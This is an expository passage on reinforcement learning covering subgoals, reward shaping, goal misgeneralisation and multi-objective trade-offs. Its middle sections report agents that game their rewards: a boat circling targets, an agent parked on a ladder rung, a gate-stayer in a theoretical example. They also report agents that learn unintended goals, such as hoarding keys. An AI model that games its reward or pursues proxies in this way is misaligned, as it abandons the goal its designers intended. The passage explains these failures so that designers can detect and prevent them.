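The doorway stands out in this comparison, so it makes a sensible subgoal. But the comparison requires some successes, and a game with a rare reward may not provide any. The agent can instead map the states it has visited and pick out those that lie on many of the shortest paths between other states. This method needs no reward, but it also picks out doorways that lead nowhere useful. The key shows up as a bottleneck only if the agent's record of a state includes what it is carrying as well as where it is.

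Other agents use a learned model to generate states they might aim for. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that most of these agents accept whatever the model generates, even states they can never reach. In a level with one key, for example, an agent might aim for a state in which it holds two. Zhao trained a second component to estimate whether the agent could reach each state and to reject the unreachable ones. This improved the performance of several kinds of planning agent.

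Language models can speed up the search for subgoals because their training text contains a great deal about keys and doors. *MIRA* (Nourzad and Joe-Wong, 2026) gets subgoals and short example routes from a language model before training starts, and stores them in a graph. When the agent's actions resemble a stored route towards a relevant subgoal, they earn a utility U. Training then uses ηA + ξU in place of the usual advantage A, which measures how much better an action is than the average action in that state. If A is close to 0 early in training and ξ = 0.4, an action with U = 0.5 still gets a push of 0.2. The weight ξ shrinks to zero as training continues, so that bad advice doesn't shape the final policy. The program queries the language model again only after the stored advice has been of no use for several episodes in a row.

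A language model can also revise its subgoals after seeing the results. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, applied this to simulated robots. A model that handles both images and text splits an instruction into subtasks and writes reward code for each. After the robot has trained, the model watches videos of it and rewrites the subtasks and code that didn't work. When the instruction was to push a package to a target, an earlier system that received only numerical results produced a robot that threw the package, while the new system produced one that walked behind the package and pushed it. On four humanoid tasks, the new system succeeded about as often as the earlier one and followed the instructions more closely, although another AI model judged how closely.

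### Proposing several subgoals and picking one

A game-playing agent built on a language model usually works in a loop. The program describes the situation in text, and the model proposes subgoals. The agent picks one, a controller pursues it, and the program checks whether the subgoal is complete before the loop starts again. The choice matters when several subgoals are available at once. For example, making a bed in Minecraft requires wool and planks, which the player can collect in either order.

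*Describe, Explain, Plan and Select* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2023) introduced DEPS, an early Minecraft agent with a separate component for choosing which subgoal to pursue next. A language model writes the plan. If a step fails, the program describes what happened, and the model explains the failure and writes a new plan. When several subgoals are open, a selector estimates how many steps each would take from the agent's current position and favours the quickest. If the agent needed wool and wood for a bed, and sheep were 20 steps away and trees 200, it would go for the wool first. This works because the bed needs both materials. Choosing between unrelated goals, such as eating and staying safe, is a different problem.

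More recent agents often revise the plan as they go or train the planner itself. *JHiMA-WebRL* (Mondal and Wang, 2026) describes both approaches in agents that carry out tasks on websites. Agent S2, from 2025, updates its plan as it completes subtasks. In Mondal and Wang's own system, a planner writes three plans for each training task, and a second model, the actor, attempts each plan seven times. If the plans succeed 5, 2 and 2 times, the first is above the average of 3, so training makes the planner more likely to write plans like it. After training, the planner writes one plan at the start of each task and can't change it.

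This system completed 37.2% of 154 test tasks, compared with 24.0% for a larger single model that Mondal and Wang trained on the same tasks. Subgoals explain little of that difference, because an actor they trained without a planner reached 35.2%. They caution that gaps of this size could come from variation between runs.

Mondal and Wang also tested whether completing subgoals predicts success. A language model judged which subgoals the agent had completed in each attempt. The share of subgoals completed predicted success with an AUROC of 0.838, meaning that a randomly chosen successful attempt would have a higher share than a randomly chosen failure about 84% of the time, counting ties as half. Kendall's tau, which measures how steadily success rose with completion, was 0.516, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

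These figures suggest that the subgoals were relevant to the tasks. They are weaker evidence that an overseer could use the subgoals to predict the outcome halfway through an attempt. The judge saw the whole attempt, and completing the last subgoal may be almost the same as completing the task. The same language model also wrote the planner's training examples and helped judge whether answers were correct. Training the planner and actor together barely changed the AUROC, which was 0.836 beforehand.

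#### A sensible choice that taught nothing

A subgoal can be relevant and still be useless to an agent that can't reach it. Ma and colleagues tested this with Jev, a model released in 2026 that chooses from a list of answers without writing any text. A program listed candidate subgoals, such as getting the key or opening the door, based on what a separate learning agent had seen. Jev picked one, and the agent earned a bonus of 0.025 for completing it, up to 0.1 per game.

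In DoorKey and a maze with four rooms, this agent finished with no successes after 20,000 steps. The same was true of agents whose subgoals were chosen at random or by fixed rules, and of an agent with no subgoals. Each version ran only once, but the shared failure suggests that Jev's choices were not the main obstacle. When Jev chose the moves itself, with a detailed written description of the map, it solved DoorKey at the same size in all 50 test games. The beginner learned very little from the bonuses because it almost never completed the subgoals Jev picked.

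The clearest example came from Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari adventure game in which the player has to get past several hazards to reach the first key. Over the first 12 million decisions of three training runs, Jev selected the key 481,153 times, which was 77.1% of its selections, and the agents got it twice. The agents completed 0.36% of all the subgoals Jev selected, compared with 1.98% of those selected at random.

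The key is the right subgoal in that room, but Jev had no information about how often the agent reached it. An estimate of difficulty like the one in DEPS might have helped. Results were mixed when the agent was given some basic training beforehand. Subgoals from Jev led to a higher score than random ones in the Atari game Seaquest (382.7 against 345.3) but a lower score in Freeway (17.2 against 19.7). Ma and colleagues had more success when Jev advised on single actions, which the learning agent could carry out immediately.

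### Giving each subtask its own credit

Subgoals can also help after an attempt is over, by showing which parts of it went well. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two attempts at a science experiment that each earn a reward of 0.4. In one, the agent fails to collect the items it needs, while in the other it collects them but misinterprets the results. Standard training gives both attempts the same credit and spreads it evenly over every step, so in the second attempt, collecting the right items gets no more credit than misinterpreting the results.

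Their method starts with a list of subtasks that the designer writes for each environment. After an attempt, the language model that made it gives itself a grade g from 1 to 5 on each subtask and names the step that decided the outcome. The program then divides the reward R among the subtasks:

rₖ = R(gₖ − 1) / Σⱼ(gⱼ − 1)

Suppose the first attempt gets a 2 for collecting and a 5 for interpreting, and the second gets the reverse. The first attempt's reward splits into 0.08 for collecting and 0.32 for interpreting, and the second's into 0.32 and 0.08. The average is 0.2 for each subtask, so the second attempt is 0.12 above average on collecting and 0.12 below on interpreting. Training reinforces the second attempt's actions around the decisive step in collecting and discourages those around the decisive step in interpreting. The shares always add up to the total reward R, so the model can't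 raise its total by grading itself generously.

| Environment | Task | Gain over standard training |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | Science experiments in a text-based world | 11.5 points (95% interval 9.8 to 13.3) |
| FrozenLake | Crossing a grid without falling into a hole | 9.8 points (7.0 to 12.8) |
| HotpotQA | Answering questions that need several searches | Within noise |
| DeepResearch | Writing research answers with search tools | Within noise |

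Terzolo and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much the subtask grades differed. In ScienceWorld, an agent often did well on one subtask and badly on another, so a single number left out a lot of information. In HotpotQA, the grades tended to rise and fall together, so splitting the reward added little.

The gains probably overstate the effect of splitting the reward, because the full method also lets the agent reflect on failed attempts and retry them, which the standard training did not. The intervals reflect only the choice of test examples, so they don't show how much the result would vary if training were repeated. Writing the subtasks took several rounds for each environment. Terzolo and colleagues recommend choosing subtasks that are stages of the task, such as planning a search and then extracting the evidence, rather than general skills such as reasoning. With general skills,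 the model tended to name the same decisive step for all of them.

### Games that do not state their goal

Every method described so far requires someone to specify what counts as finishing. In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small interactive games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, the player gets no instructions and has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

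A player can approach such a game by treating possible goals as guesses and testing them. Suppose a level contains blue tiles and a flag, and the player suspects that the goal is either to collect every tile or to reach the flag. Collecting every tile on the way to the flag would complete the level under either guess, so the player would not learn which was right. If the player instead goes straight to the flag and the level ends, the player learns that the tiles were unnecessary and can use that knowledge in the next level.

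*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reported that humans could solve all its environments, while the best score from a leading AI model was 0.50% in the paper's April revision. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16% by 24 July, according to the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026).

The latest verified scores, in the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), are for a single model tested in two ways. They differ in the harness, the software that passes observations to the model and carries out its moves:

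| Harness | GPT-6 Astra's score on 3 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Standard, the same for every provider | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter, with OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context | 99.9% |

The foundation treats 62.7% as the standard figure for comparing models. A model's context is the information available when it chooses a move, including what it has kept from earlier in the game. The gap of 37 points therefore suggests that much of the remaining difficulty lay in retaining what the model had already learned about a game. The scores show that an AI system can now win games without being told their goals, but not whether GPT-6 Astra sets itself explicit subgoals.

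## When an agent pursues the subgoal instead of the goal

Subgoals make a long game easier to learn, but an agent can end up pursuing a subgoal at the expense of the goal it was meant to serve. This happens in two ways. The first, which the online guide *Reward Function Design* calls specification gaming, occurs when the designer rewards the subgoal itself and the agent earns more by repeating it than by moving on. The second is goal misgeneralisation, in which the reward is right but the agent learns a different goal, as in CoinRun.

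### Rewarding the subgoal

Researchers have known about the first problem for decades. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a program that steered a bicycle for getting closer to its destination. The program learned to circle the destination, collecting points each time it came closer again. In 2016, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark described a boat-racing game in which the agent got points for hitting targets along the course. The agent drove in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly without finishing the lap. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar problem in robot football, where rewards for getting the ball can outweigh the reward for scoring.

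Making the extra reward smaller may not fix the problem. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) give an example in which even a small reward for the subgoal leads to the worst possible behaviour. The example has three states and can be pictured as a player waiting beside a gate that opens at random. The player loses 1 for each step spent in the gateway, gains M for taking the treasure beyond it, and then goes back to waiting.

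| State | True reward per step | "Move" leads to | "Stay" leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | The gate with probability ε, otherwise waiting | Waiting |
| Gate (the subgoal) | −1 | The treasure | The gate |
| Treasure (the goal) | M | Waiting | Waiting |

Play never ends, so Marklund and colleagues judge a policy by its average reward per step. Suppose M = 20 and ε = 1/50. An agent that always moves waits for 50 steps on average, then spends one step at the gate and one at the treasure. It earns −1 + 20 = 19 every 52 steps, an average of 0.37 per step, which is the best possible. The worst policy is to move to the gate and stay there, which earns −1 on every step.

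Now suppose the designer wants to encourage the agent to use the gate and changes the reward there from −1 to 1. The treasure is still worth 20 times as much. A round trip now earns 21 in 52 steps, or 0.40 per step, but staying at the gate earns 1 per step. Training therefore favours staying at the gate, which ranks last under the designer's true reward.

This happens because the agent can be at the gate on every step but can reach the treasure only about once every 52 steps. With these numbers, any gate reward above about 0.39 has the same effect. If the gate opened more often, a reward of 1 could be safe. For example, with ε = 1/15, a round trip takes 17 steps and earns 1.24 per step, so the agent would keep moving. The best policy changes at ε = 1/19.

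### Measuring the confusion of means and ends

Marklund and colleagues call this mistake conflation, because the reward function mixes up what a state is worth in itself with what it is worth as a step towards something else. If r is the true reward, V the value of each state under the best policy, and r̂ the reward used in training, then r̂ conflates r and V when

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV

for some constants c > 0 and k, and some β above 0 and up to 1. The constants only stretch or shift the scale, which doesn't change the ranking of policies. The number β is the degree of conflation. At β = 1, the training reward is simply the value.

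In a game that never ends, V is a relative value: the total reward the agent can expect from a state onwards, after subtracting the best average reward from every step. If the waiting state has a value of 0, the gate has a value of 18.27. Being there saves an average of 50 steps of waiting, each worth 0.365. The treasure has a value of 19.63. Mixing these values with the true rewards gives the following results:

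| Degree of conflation β | Reward at the gate | Reward at the treasure | Average for always moving | Average for staying at the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 20 | **0.37** | −1 |
| 0.05 | −0.04 | 19.98 | **0.38** | −0.04 |
| 0.10 | 0.93 | 19.96 | 0.40 | **0.93** |
| 1 | 18.27 | 19.63 | 0.73 | **18.27** |

The best policy changes at a β of about 0.07, which is below the β of about 0.10 that corresponds to the designer's gate reward of 1. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any β above 0, however small, the policy that maximises the training reward becomes the worst one if M is large enough and ε small enough. A larger treasure makes the gate more valuable, and a smaller ε makes the treasure harder to revisit.

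The theorem applies only to this three-state game. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever an agent can rarely revisit a highly rewarding state but can easily stay in a state that has high value and gives little reward. They leave a more general theorem to future work and add that the rewards in real systems are unlikely to be an exact mixture of r and V.

### Rewards learned from people's choices

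A reward function can favour a subgoal even if nobody wrote a reward for it. Many systems learn their reward function from people's choices between pairs of short clips. Suppose one clip ends with the player at the top of a ladder that leads to a key, and the other with the player at the bottom. A person who knows the game would probably choose the first because of what comes next. The standard method assumes that people judge a clip only by the rewards inside it, so it assigns a high reward to being at the top of the ladder.

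Marklund and colleagues prove a strong version of this for clips that last one step. They assume that people's choices depend on the reward in the clip plus the value of its final state. With unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals V up to a constant, so β is 1. In the gate game with ε = 1/50, this makes staying at the gate the best policy whenever the treasure is worth more than about 1.02. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

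Their main example from a real game is Montezuma's Revenge, the Atari game from the previous section, in which the player has to use a ladder to get the key and complete the level. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned reward functions, and the agent trained on Montezuma's Revenge stayed on the ladder's top rung. In Marklund and colleagues' account, completing the level ends the game, so the agent can earn that reward only once, but it can stay on the top rung indefinitely.

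In another Atari game, Private Eye, the agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, and the learned reward kept rising. The agent sometimes jumped at the suspect and missed, which suggests that almost catching him increased the learned reward. Marklund and colleagues treat this as a separate phenomenon. A near miss resembles success but, unlike climbing the ladder, isn't a step towards it.

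### Bonuses that cancel out

In their textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advise designers not to use the reward to tell the agent how to reach its goal. Designers who follow this advice avoid treating a subgoal as the goal, but their agent must search for a distant reward without help. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) presents a way to give the agent hints without changing which policies are best.

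Adding rewards to speed up learning is known as reward shaping, and their version is potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which estimates how promising the state is. When the agent goes from s to s′, it receives a bonus on top of its normal reward:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ close to 1, reaching a more promising state earns a bonus, and going back costs about the same amount. Over three steps from s₀ to s₃, the discounted bonuses are:

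F₁ + γF₂ + γ²F₃ = [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The potentials of intermediate states cancel in the same way on a path of any length. If the game ends at s₃ and the designer sets Φ to 0 there, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent's play cannot change that number, so the bonus shifts every policy's return from s₀ by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

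#### Counting material in chess

Suppose a chess program receives the usual 1, 0 or −1 at the end of each game, without discounting. Its designer wants to encourage it to win pieces, and sets Φ to 0.1 times its lead in material, counting 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. In one game, the program wins a knight, later sacrifices a rook, and then gives checkmate:

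| Event | Material lead afterwards | Φ afterwards | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | – |
| Wins a knight | +3 | 0.3 | +0.3 |
| Sacrifices a rook | −2 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Gives checkmate | Game over | 0 | +0.2 |

The bonuses add up to 0, so the return is 1, the same as for any other win. The program still gets an early signal that winning a knight is usually good.

An ordinary bonus of 0.1 per point of captured material would change the goal. The opponent starts with 39 points of material, so a program that captured all of it and then drew would receive 3.9, while one that won a knight and then quickly gave checkmate would receive only 1.3.

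The cancellation also depends on setting the potential to 0 at the end of the game. If the designer used the final material lead instead, the win in the table would have a return of 0.8. A draw with a lead of 11 points would have a return of 1.1, so the program would choose the draw over the win.

#### What the theorem assumes

For games of finite length, *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives the only requirement on the potential as being zero at the end. The potential can change during training, so the designer can improve it along the way. For games that never end, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the condition that the potential stays within fixed bounds. The bonus must also use the same discount factor as the agent's return, or the terms won't cancel.

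A game that runs out of time may stop in a state with a nonzero potential, which leaves a small remainder. After 324 steps with γ = 0.99, this remainder is about 4% of that potential.

Ng and colleagues also proved that if the designer knows nothing about how the game works, potential-based bonuses are the only additions to the reward that are certain to preserve the best policies. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extended this result to designers with some kinds of partial knowledge.

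*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that giving a milestone bonus only once stops the agent from collecting it repeatedly but can still change which route the agent prefers. Suppose the door in DoorKey is already open, and the goal, which gives a reward of 1, is 20 steps away directly or 30 by way of the key. With γ = 0.99, the direct route has a return of 0.83. A one-time bonus of 0.3 for picking up the key on step 10 raises the return of the longer route from 0.75 to 1.02, so the agent fetches a key it doesn't need. If the designer instead gave a potential of 0.3 to states in which the agent holds the key, later steps would cancel the bonus and the direct route would still have the higher return.

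#### The same numbers as a potential and as a reward

The gate game shows how much depends on the form of the bonus. Using V as the reward gives the highest possible degree of conflation. Using V as the potential is harmless. There is no discounting in this game, so the bonus is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and the table shows the expected reward for each action:

| State and action | True reward plus bonus, with V as the potential | V as the reward |
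|---|---|---|
| Waiting, move | 0.37 | 0 |
| Waiting, stay | 0 | 0 |
| Gate, move | 0.37 | 18.27 |
| Gate, stay | −1 | 18.27 |
| Treasure, either action | 0.37 | 19.63 |

With V as the potential, arriving at the gate earns a large bonus but staying there earns none, so the agent still loses 1 per step there. The better action also has the higher immediate reward, so an agent could find the best policy by looking one step ahead, without waiting for the treasure.

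The same happens with discounting. If the potentials in the corridor from the first section are the values of always walking (8.1, 9 and 10), each step earns 0 after shaping, while stopping earns −2.1, −3 or −4, depending on the square. A designer who knew V wouldn't need to train an agent, so in practice, potentials are rough guesses at V.

### Good hints and bad hints

The theorem describes which policies are best, but an agent may take a long time to find them. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as an agent that gets no bonuses but starts with the potential added to its Q-values. A poor potential is therefore like a poor first guess, which the agent has to correct through experience. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can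 slow learning without limit.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured the effect in MiniGrid, the family of games that includes DoorKey. In LavaCrossing, the agent has to cross a 9×9 grid through the only gap in a line of lava. It sees just the squares near it, and stepping into the lava ends the game with a reward of 0. They compared a potential based on the straight-line distance to the goal with one based on the shortest route through the gap. A third bonus rewarded progress in a straight line but took nothing away when the agent moved back, so it was not potential-based. Each version had ten training runs:

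| Bonus | Final success rate | Runs that never learned | Early training games that ended in lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 1 | 22.5% |
| Potential, straight-line distance | 61% | 3 | 53.3% |
| Potential, shortest route | 93% | 0 | 28.9% |
| Progress only, nothing taken away | 0% | 10 | 7.7% |

The agents with the third bonus went round in loops. Moving back and forth between two squares takes six actions, including turns, and earns up to 0.118 each time. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, repeating this forever earns about 2 in total, roughly as much as reaching the goal. None of ten further runs in a version of the game with walls instead of lava learned the task either.

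The shortest-route potential helped because the agent's main difficulty was finding the gap. The evidence that it sped up learning compared with no bonus was borderline in this experiment (p = 0.0499) but clearer when the agent had a smaller field of view (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential, which can point towards the lava, showed no clear benefit in either case.

Both potentials also led to more deaths early in training. They were negative everywhere except at the end of the game, where they were 0, so dying earned a bonus. With the straight-line potential, stepping into lava halfway across earned about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. The bonuses for a whole game come to the same total whether the agent dies or succeeds, so dying is never the best policy, but an agent that is still learning may not have discovered that yet.

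In the version with walls and the smaller field of view, three of ten agents with the shortest-route potential got stuck in loops and never learned, while all ten agents without a bonus learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was a small positive bonus that the agent received even when it stood still. They changed the potential to turn that bonus into a penalty, but two of ten agents still never learned, and the failure remains unexplained.

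### Learning the wrong goal from the right reward

An agent can also pursue a subgoal that never earned it a reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the 2022 study behind the CoinRun example in the first section, includes a second game in which this happened. The agent explores a maze with keys and chests. Each chest takes one key to open, and only opening chests earns a reward. During training, there were twice as many chests as keys and the chests were easy to find, so an agent that collected every key and opened chests along the way did well.

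The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which the screen displayed in a corner. The researchers suggest that the agent learned to value keys partly because it came across them more often than it received rewards.

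This looks like conflation, but shaping would not fix it because the reward was already correct. The problem was the training levels, which seldom penalised the agent for collecting keys. Changing the levels can help. In CoinRun, randomising the coin's position in 2% of the training levels made the agent run past it much less often.

It is hard to know in advance how much variety is enough. The same researchers trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to that corner. They then retrained it with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. The agent kept relying on the location until that region was quite large, even though going straight to the corner no longer always led to the cheese.

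*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* used standard training, which optimizes average return, so rare levels have little influence on what the agent learns. Suppose the coin is in an unusual place in 1% of CoinRun levels, and an agent that always runs right misses it there. Its average return is still 0.99 out of a possible 1, so learning to reach the coin in those levels would add only 0.01.

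*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a different aim, minimising the agent's worst-case regret. Regret is the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent gets. The agent that always runs right has a regret of 1 in the unusual levels, so these levels become the most important to fix. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training comes close to the highest average return, but not when it comes close to the lowest worst-case regret. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than standard training, although they did not always find the policy with the lowest worst-case regret. They also can't help with a situation that never appears among the levels available for training.

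### Predicting goals from training history

When several goals fit the training levels equally well, an agent's earlier training may affect which one it learns. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether they could predict this. They trained agents to find an object in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained some of them to find a different object. The 12 possible goals combined three colours with four shapes. After training, they tested each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, playing 100 games for each of 276 pairs. Some of the test objects had colours or shapes that no agent had been trained to find.

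Most of the agents' preferences between these objects were consistent, although nothing in the training required them to be. For each agent, Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give every object a score, much like a chess rating. In 89.7% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

The agent often kept its preferences from the first stage after the second. If both goals shared a feature, such as a cross shape, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger, and the agent learned less about the second goal's new features.

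Brown and Young then built a model that predicts these preferences from the training history alone, which they call latent policy gradients. It gives each colour and shape a weight, and the value of an object depends on the weights of its features. Training on a goal changes the weights until that goal reaches a fixed value, 1/τ. If φ lists the goal's features, w holds the weights, and v = φ·Sw is the goal's current value, the change is approximately:

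w ← w + [(1/τ − v) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

The matrix S allows some features to have more influence than others, and allows training on one feature to affect the value of another. Without these effects, the rule is simple: it divides the missing value equally among the goal's features. Suppose the target value is 4, all weights start at 0, and the agent trains first on red crosses and then on black crosses:

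| Feature | Weight after red crosses | Weight after black crosses as well | Weight after black crosses alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Cross | 2 | 3 | 2 |

When the second stage begins, a black cross already has a value of 2 for its shape. Training then divides the remaining 2 points between "black" and "cross". The weight for red doesn't change, since no red objects appear in this stage. A red cross now has a value of 5 and a black cross only 4, so the simplified model predicts that the agent will choose its old goal, the red cross, about 73% of the time, even though its latest training rewarded only the black cross.

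The full model uses the same 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. It predicted preferences better than a model based only on the last stage of training. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one training stage, it also worked for agents with two. A version that left out the order of the stages did nearly as well.

These results come from one type of network in one type of maze, with at most two stages of training and one run per training history. Even the preference for particular features may not carry over to other agents. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour, but in the 2022 study, an agent trained to find a yellow diagonal line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

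If early goals also persist in other games, an agent trained on subgoals first might continue to value a subgoal after the designer has removed its reward. Brown and Young's experiments do not test this directly, because their objects were separate goals and neither was a step towards the other.

### Testing for the failure

A designer can look for the first problem before training starts. For each rewarded state where the agent could stay or easily return, the designer compares the reward per step for doing so with the average reward per step for completing the whole task. In the gate game, the agent would earn 1 per step the first way and 0.40 the second, so the reward favors the subgoal over the goal. Larger games have too many possible loops to check by hand, so the designer also needs to measure success separately from the training reward, for example by counting finished laps as well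 as points.

If a trained agent misbehaves, its training reward helps identify the cause. The boat that drove in circles scored highly on the reward its designers had written, so they needed to change the reward. The agent that collected spare keys was losing reward by doing so. It had learned the wrong goal and needed different training levels.

A single test may not show which wrong goal an agent has learned. When researchers moved the coin in CoinRun, the agent's behavior could be explained by a learned goal of either moving right or reaching the wall at the end. To distinguish between these, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through every time, so moving right was the better explanation.

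The agent's behaviour did not match its value estimates. The agent had an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated the value of each state during training. The critic gave the highest values to states just before the wall, whether or not a coin was present, with no significant difference between the two cases. A designer who looked only at the critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

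The test also has to distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill. An agent that dies or gets stuck may miss the coin because the new level is too hard. In a small grid game, the 2022 study compared how well an agent's moves fitted two explanations, that it was heading for some goal or that it was following a fixed rule without one. The study put the probability that the agent was pursuing a goal at over 99% for one that reliably went to the wrong square, and at about 7% for one that had memorised its route and got lost from a new starting point. This calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger games, where designers have to rely on simpler checks, such as whether the agent still avoids obstacles and reaches some recognisable destination.

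Such tests can only distinguish between goals that somebody has thought of. Designers can find candidates in the training records, such as objects and places that usually appeared just before a reward, or goals from earlier stages of training. If an agent fails a test, the designer can add similar levels to its training, but should hold back other kinds of level for the next test. Otherwise, the agent may pass by learning another shortcut that works in every level it has seen.

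## Deciding how several goals trade off

Some goals compete at every step, like the bunny's need to eat and its need to avoid the wolf. The designer has to decide what counts as a good compromise before building a mechanism to choose between them.

Consider a game in which the agent gathers food and water. On each step it receives a vector reward, which is a list of numbers with one for each goal: (1, 0) for a unit of food and (0, 1) for a unit of water. Its return is then a list too. Suppose there is no discounting and the agent has three policies, each of which produces the same totals in every game:

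| Policy | Food | Water |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

With a single reward, the designer could rank the policies by their returns, but with two, A gathers more food than C and less water. One policy is clearly better than another only if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no available policy is clearly better than it. If the agent can choose only among these three, all of them are Pareto-optimal. A fourth policy that scored (3, 4) would not be, because C gathers as much water and more food. The designer can use this test to rule out policies that are clearly worse than another, but needs a different rule to choose among the rest.

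### Rules for choosing a compromise

The simplest rule is a weighted sum, which multiplies each goal's return by a weight and adds the results. It is the most common form of scalarisation, which means combining several rewards into one number. A lexicographic order ranks the goals by priority and uses a lower goal only to choose between policies that are equally good for every higher one. Maximin chooses the policy whose lowest return across the goals is highest.

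Threshold rules set a level that is good enough for a goal. One version counts how many goals reach their thresholds. Another maximises one goal among the policies that reach a threshold on a second goal, or, if none do, picks the policy that comes closest to that threshold.

| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 0.5 each | 5 | 5 | 4 | A or B |
| Weighted sum, 0.7 for food and 0.3 for water | 7 | 3 | 4 | A |
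| Lexicographic, food first | 10, then 0 | 0, then 10 | 4, then 4 | A |
| Lexicographic, water first | 0, then 10 | 10, then 0 | 4, then 4 | B |
| Maximin | 0 | 0 | 4 | **C** |
| Thresholds reached, both set at 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | **C** |
| Thresholds reached, both set at 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | A or B |
| Most water with at least 3 food | 0 | Too little food | 4 | **C** |

Suppose policy A scores 10 for food and 0 for water, B scores 0 for food and 10 for water, and C scores 4 for both. If an agent picks the policy with the highest weighted sum, no weights select C. With weight w on food and 1 − w on water, A scores 10w and B scores 10(1 − w). At least one of these is 5 or more, while C always scores 4. If C scored 6 for both, any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it. On a graph with food on one axis and water on the other, the original C lies in a dent below the straight line from A to B. *Scalar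 reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) points out that Pareto-optimal policies in such dents can be good compromises that no weighted sum will favour.

Maximin also has a weakness, because its choice depends on the units used to measure each return. Suppose policy C scores (4, 4) and policy D scores (3, 9), with food listed first. Maximin selects C, whose lowest return is 4, over D, whose lowest is 3. If the game counted food in half-units, C would score (8, 4) and D would score (6, 9), so maximin would select D.

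Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe two rules from fairness research that fall between maximin and a weighted sum. The generalised Gini rule sorts each policy's returns from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the most weight. It selects C over A and B when the lowest return has more than 60% of the weight. With two goals, Nash social welfare is the square root of the product of the returns, which is 0 for A and B and 4 for C. It ranks D above C whether food is counted in whole units or half-units, because changing the unit multiplies every policy's score by the same factor.

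### Averages and single games

An agent that tosses a coin at the start of each game to choose between A and B averages 5 food and 5 water, which is better than C on both goals. Mixtures of A and B fill the dent in the graph, so C is no longer Pareto-optimal if only averages matter. More generally, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* that, in finite games that never return to an earlier state, the average totals an agent can achieve are exactly the mixtures of those it can achieve with policies that use neither chance nor memory.

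Yet the coin-tossing agent never ends a game with 5 of each. It always runs out of either food or water. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, distinguish two ways of applying a rule when results vary. The scalarised expected return averages the totals first and then applies the rule, while the expected scalarised return applies the rule to each game and then averages the scores. With maximin, they give opposite answers:

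| Policy | Maximin applied to the average totals | Average of the maximin scores for each game |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0 | 0 |
| C | 4 | **4** |
| Coin toss between A and B | **5** | 0 |

If the agent adds its food and water to a store that lasts for many games, the first column makes sense. If it has to live on what it gathers in each game, the designer should use the second.

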